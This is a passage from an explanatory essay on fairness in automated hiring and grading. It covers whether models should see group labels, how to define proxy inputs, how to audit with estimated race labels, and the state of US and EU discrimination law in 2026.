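The usual objection to hiding the group is that the remaining inputs can still reveal it, although how much they reveal varies greatly. A human marker may recognise a student's handwriting, but a model can detect signs that people miss, such as traces of race that physicians could not see in clinical notes.

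The analogy with anonymous marking is also weak because a model that never sees names can still copy the bias of the people who marked its training answers, if they knew the names. A closer equivalent would be to hide the names from the people who mark the training answers, which is easy to do for any new set.

A blind rule can also misjudge people when the same input means different things in different groups. Suppose a site predicts from CVs who will do well in a job, and 70% of both men and women without a career gap do well. Suppose also that most women with a gap took time off to look after children and perform as well as other candidates, while men's gaps more often follow a dismissal.

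| Candidates with a career gap | Number | Do well in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 150 (50%) |
| Women | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| All | 400 | 220 (55%) |

A blind model predicts 55% for everyone with a gap, which is 15 points too low for the women and 5 points too high for the men. If the site shortlists people with a prediction above 60%, it rejects all 100 women, although they are as good as the candidates without gaps. The women's error is larger because there are fewer of them, so the average is closer to the men's rate.

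A model that knew each candidate's sex would predict 70% and 50%, which is right on average for both groups. But a man who had spent two years raising a child would score lower than a woman with the same CV because of what other men did. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) describes a similar dilemma for race under Title VII, the main American law against job discrimination. According to the paper, blinding a hiring model seems to comply with the law but doesn't necessarily reduce bias, while a model that can see race could use it to reduce bias. Congress further limited the second option in 1991, when it banned employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

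Sometimes a better input removes the dilemma. If the application form asks why a candidate stopped working, a blind model can learn that time off for childcare doesn't lower performance, and this helps fathers as much as mothers. But the developer first has to notice that this information is missing, and an audit by group is a good way to find out.

Another response is to delete every input that stands in for the group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Barocas and Selbst, who point out that such inputs are often relevant to the decision and conclude that the only way to be sure of not systematically disadvantaging a protected group is to make all the decisions less accurate. That may be true when the groups differ in the construct itself, but it is not true of the career gap, where the rule that was unfair to women was also the less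 accurate one.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes reducing an input's "proxy capacity", the extent to which it can stand in for the group, as a compromise between deleting the input and leaving it unchanged. A simple invented version would replace each essay's word count with its rank within the writer's own group, so the ranks alone would reveal nothing about group. But the method requires everyone's group label, and two essays of the same length could get different values, so it loses the identical treatment that made blindness attractive.

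### What makes an input a proxy

Before deleting proxies, a developer has to decide which inputs are proxies. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson calls this the "hard proxy problem". *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) sorts the existing answers into three types.

The statistical type depends on why an input is useful. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines a proxy as an input that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the protected trait. For example, a life insurer that is legally barred from using genetic information might use membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members tend to carry the gene, so it is a proxy. A ZIP code isn't a proxy for race on this account, although many people would call it one, because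 it predicts loan repayment partly through income and wealth and would still do so among people of the same race. The career gap isn't a proxy for sex either, because it predicts performance among men, yet the blind rule that used it underrated women by 15 points.

Historical accounts define a proxy by how its connection to the protected trait arose. Hellman once proposed, and then criticised, the view that an input is a proxy if a history of discrimination or injustice explains its correlation with the protected trait. Johnson's version doesn't require a correlation today, as long as past discrimination explains why the input picks out the people it does. Under these accounts, the ZIP code is a proxy but the Facebook group probably isn't, because people would join it even if nobody had ever discriminated against them. The "leadership" tag in the earlier recruitment example would be a proxy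 if discrimination explains why managers gave the title "team lead" to fewer women.

The third type, used in US constitutional law, depends on intention. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. It held that the preference was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women, and not merely in spite of that effect. By this definition, almost no input to a machine-learning model is a proxy, because nobody chose it to exclude a group.

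Hellman argues that people use the word in all three ways and that no fact about language can settle which is correct. The useful question is whether the law, or a moral judgement, should treat a decision based on the input as if it were based on the protected trait. She thinks the answer depends on two disputes. The first is whether discriminating "because of" a trait requires the decision-maker to take the trait as a reason, or only requires the trait to be a cause of the decision. If the trait must be a reason, a model would hardly ever discriminate by proxy, because it has no reasons of its own. The second is why the law protects some traits and not others.

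She answers that causes are enough and that the law protects traits like race and sex because treating people differently by them tends to demean them. On this view, a model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is using a proxy for sex, because rejecting them expresses much the same thing as rejecting women. ZIP code in lending is a closer case, but it is plausibly a proxy for race because people remember how banks once refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods. A college that prefers applicants whose parents have no degree is not using a proxy for race, even if it does so to admit more Black and Latino students.

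Hellman doesn't defend those two answers in the paper, and someone who rejects either will reach different verdicts. Her account also works best for inputs with a public meaning. A hundred small choices of wording in a CV may identify a woman as reliably as the name of her college does, but the combination doesn't express anything to anyone. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* calls such combinations complex proxies, and language models are good at using them.

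A DIF or DAF analysis doesn't require the auditor to classify each input, since it compares the results of equally good people and can find a difference whatever its cause. But the proxy problem returns when the auditor chooses the fair attribute, which is the basis for treating people as equally good. An auditor who matches a lender's applicants on ZIP code as well as income has already decided that ZIP code is a legitimate basis for lending.

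### A blind evaluator and an informed auditor

The evaluator and the auditor can each know or not know the group label, which gives four arrangements. Arguments about unawareness often cover only the two in which both know it or neither does.

| | Auditor has the labels | Auditor has no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator is blind | Identical work gets identical scores, and the auditor can measure gaps between equally good people | Identical work gets identical scores, but nobody can measure the gaps |
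| Evaluator sees the label | Identical work may get different scores, and the auditor can measure whether this helps | Identical work may get different scores, and nobody can measure the effect |

The arguments about equal rules and anonymous marking apply only to the evaluator. If an auditor learns after the scoring that a candidate is a woman, that knowledge can't affect her score. The remaining objection to informed auditing is privacy. Organisations can reduce the privacy risk by keeping group labels away from the scoring system, as Assuncao's procedure for AI graders does. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, by Elzayn, Black and colleagues, describes how Meta went further and began working with the survey firm YouGov to ask users about their race outside its platform, using cryptography to protect individual answers.

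The top left arrangement is usually the best one, but it doesn't settle what the developer may do with the audit results. Suppose an audit finds that a grader is too harsh on one group's written explanations, and the developer halves the weight of that category. The new formula still ignores group and applies the same weights to everyone. But the developer chose it after looking at results by group, so the choice was group-conscious.

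Some people think that this is discrimination. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for discrimination against the other candidates. Hellman disagrees about neutral measures in general. On her account, a college's intention to increase diversity doesn't turn a preference for first-generation students into a racial one.

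A DIF analysis can separate the wish for equal group outcomes from the wish to treat equally good candidates alike, two motives that this debate often confuses. Changing a grader's weights to close a gap that consists entirely of impact would only balance the groups. Removing the hidden penalty from the invented shortlist would raise the focal group's success rate from 54% to 64% and create a gap where there was none, so a wish for equal outcomes can't explain that correction.

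A critic could reply that auditors still choose which groups to check and which errors to fix. A developer can partly answer this by looking for errors in both directions and fixing only those with a cause that would be a problem whichever group it affected, such as a grader that rewards length. Timing also matters, because the *Ricci* majority distinguished New Haven, where candidates had already taken the exam and were expecting promotions, from an employer who considers, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An audit on trial data before the system affects anyone is therefore easier to defend than a change to the weights after candidates have received their scores.

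### Estimating labels that nobody collected

Many auditors have no group labels. Elzayn and colleagues note that companies and government agencies rarely hold data on individuals' race. American employers may soon have less reason to collect it. The Trump administration is trying to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of them report their workforce demographics each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026).

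The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. It starts with the census figures for the surname and adjusts them for the neighbourhood. For someone called Smith, the odds of being Black rather than white are 23 to 71. If a Black American is six times as likely as a white American to live in Smith's neighbourhood, the odds become 138 to 71, or about two to one.

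#### How wrong labels distort a gap

Suppose a site shortlists 60% of reference candidates and 45% of focal candidates, the groups are the same size, and a random 10% of each group have the wrong label. The shortlisting rate is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 45% = 58.5% for people labelled "reference" and 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 60% = 46.5% for those labelled "focal", so the measured gap is 12 points when the true gap is 15.

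The distortion is larger for a small focal group. If only 10% of candidates are in the focal group, the same error rate makes half of the people labelled focal reference candidates. The success rate among everyone labelled focal is then 52.5%, and the measured gap falls to 7.3 points.

Mislabelling also affects matched comparisons. In the Mantel-Haenszel example, the odds ratio was 2 in every stratum. With 10% of the labels wrong, the measured ratio would be about 1.7 in the low stratum, where most students are in the focal group, and about 1.6 in the high stratum, where few are. Random errors can therefore make DIF look smaller and slightly non-uniform. An auditor who knows the error rates, for example from a small survey, can correct for this. With two equal groups and 10% errors, the auditor would divide the measured gap by 0.8, which widens the margin of error by a quarter.

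Real labelling errors aren't random, and they can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a recruitment model marks people down for having a distinctive surname. It shortlists 60% of reference candidates, 60% of focal candidates with common surnames and 40% of those with distinctive ones. If half the focal group has a distinctive surname, the true gap is 10 points. An auditor who labels people by surname will put only those with distinctive surnames in the focal group and measure a gap of 20 points.

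#### Bounds on the true gap

Elzayn and colleagues use each person's probability of belonging to a group, without assigning the person to one. From these probabilities they compute two estimates that, under certain conditions, fall on either side of the true gap.

| Neighbourhood | Focal share | Reference shortlisted | Focal shortlisted | Everyone shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20% | 60% | 50% | 58% |
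| South | 80% | 55% | 45% | 47% |

Overall, the site shortlists 59% of reference candidates and 46% of focal candidates, so the true gap is 13 points. The auditor knows only the focal shares and the last column.

The probabilistic estimate counts each person as a member of both groups, weighted by the probability of belonging to each. Someone from North counts as 0.2 of a focal candidate and 0.8 of a reference candidate. This gives rates of 49.2% and 55.8%, a gap of 6.6 points. That gap is too small because the estimate leaves out the difference between the groups within each neighbourhood.

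The linear estimate comes from fitting a straight line to the neighbourhoods' success rates. Success falls by 11 points as the focal share rises from 20% to 80%, so it would fall by 18.3 points between 0% and 100%. This estimate is too large because it attributes the disadvantage of living in South entirely to group.

The general formulas are

probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

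linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

where D is the focal group's true rate minus the reference group's, Y is the result, B is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group, and b is the estimated probability that B is 1. Cov and Var are the covariance and variance, and E averages the covariance over the people compared. In the example D is −13, and the two corrections give −13 + 6.4 = −6.6 and −13 − 5.3 = −18.3.

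The true gap lies between the estimates if the two covariances have the same sign. Here both are negative, because focal candidates do worse than their neighbours and people of either group do worse in South. If people in South instead did five points better than those in North, the true gap would be 7 points and the estimates would be 0.6 and 1.7, both far too low. An auditor therefore needs real labels for at least a small sample to check the signs. In tests on voter records and on data from COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, Elzayn and colleagues got bounds up to 5.5 times tighter than an earlier method's.

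The method also works for gaps within a subset of people, so an auditor could apply it to each band of a matching variable. The probabilities then have to be right within each band. If few high scorers belong to the focal group, a surname that implies a 50% chance of membership across all candidates implies a lower chance among high scorers.

In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti et al. (2025) calculate how unfair a model could be to the true groups in the worst case when the auditor knows only estimated groups. Adjusting the model's predictions to be accurate across the estimated groups significantly reduced that worst case. An estimated group can also be more useful to study than the true one. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of toxic language detection, where a writer's dialect may matter more to performance than their race,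 although a legal audit could still require race.

### The law in late 2026

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice falls more harshly on one group. A blind evaluator is well protected against claims of disparate treatment but can still cause disparate impact.

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. DIF evidence is most useful for the second and third steps, since the first usually depends on raw rates. Under 1978 federal guidelines, agencies generally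 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, but the invented shortlist would meet that threshold.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that those guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The office said disparate impact should lead to liability only where it suggests intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and would require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A company could argue that an AI "leadership" score is such a procedure.

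The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts do not have to follow it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has moved in the same direction. On June 30 it rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the legal question for any screening device is still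 whether it measures what the job requires, which psychometricians would call a question about the construct.

Students have less protection than workers. The text of Title VI, which covers schools and other federally funded programmes, has never included disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own regulations to limit them to intentional discrimination. An American student who thinks an AI grader marks down people of her ethnicity would therefore find it hard to bring a federal claim based only on a gap in grades between groups.

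The Supreme Court may soon say more about neutral rules with a group-conscious purpose. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, describes a lawsuit over four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. A parents' group says the district designed a race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. A court originally dismissed the suit because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will consider whether a group must show that a neutral policy harmed it disproportionately before it can prove intentional discrimination. The shortlist example shows why a comparison with the applicant pool can miss a penalty on a group with stronger applicants, though it doesn't show that this happened in Maryland.

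#### New York City

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially help to decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, comparing groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

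These are raw rates, so the audit can't distinguish impact from DIF. The audit would give the invented shortlist a perfect ratio of 1. A hiring test with pass rates of 75% and 45% and no DIF would get 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to change anything. The city's guidance also rules out estimated labels, so an auditor can't use BISG to fill in missing ones.

#### The European Union

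The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits processing sensitive data, which include data revealing a person's racial or ethnic origin, religion or health, but not sex or age. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and evaluating students' learning. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) explains that Article 10(5) lets developers process sensitive data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and keep the data from other parties. This last condition may make it harder to have an outside auditor hold the labels.

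These rules also apply to estimated labels. Papageorgiou argues that an estimate of someone's ethnicity is sensitive data even if it is wrong, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that data count as sensitive if they can indirectly reveal a sensitive trait. A surname or postcode may therefore become sensitive when an auditor uses it to infer ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and delaying the obligations for high-risk systems, so developers need to check which version applies.

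European discrimination law may also treat some proxies more strictly than American law does. In 1990 the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, although not every woman is pregnant. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, propose two tests for applying this reasoning to algorithms. The first is whether an input can act as a proxy for a protected trait, and the second is whether the system uses it that way. The classification matters to companies because EU law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination, whereas a company can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.
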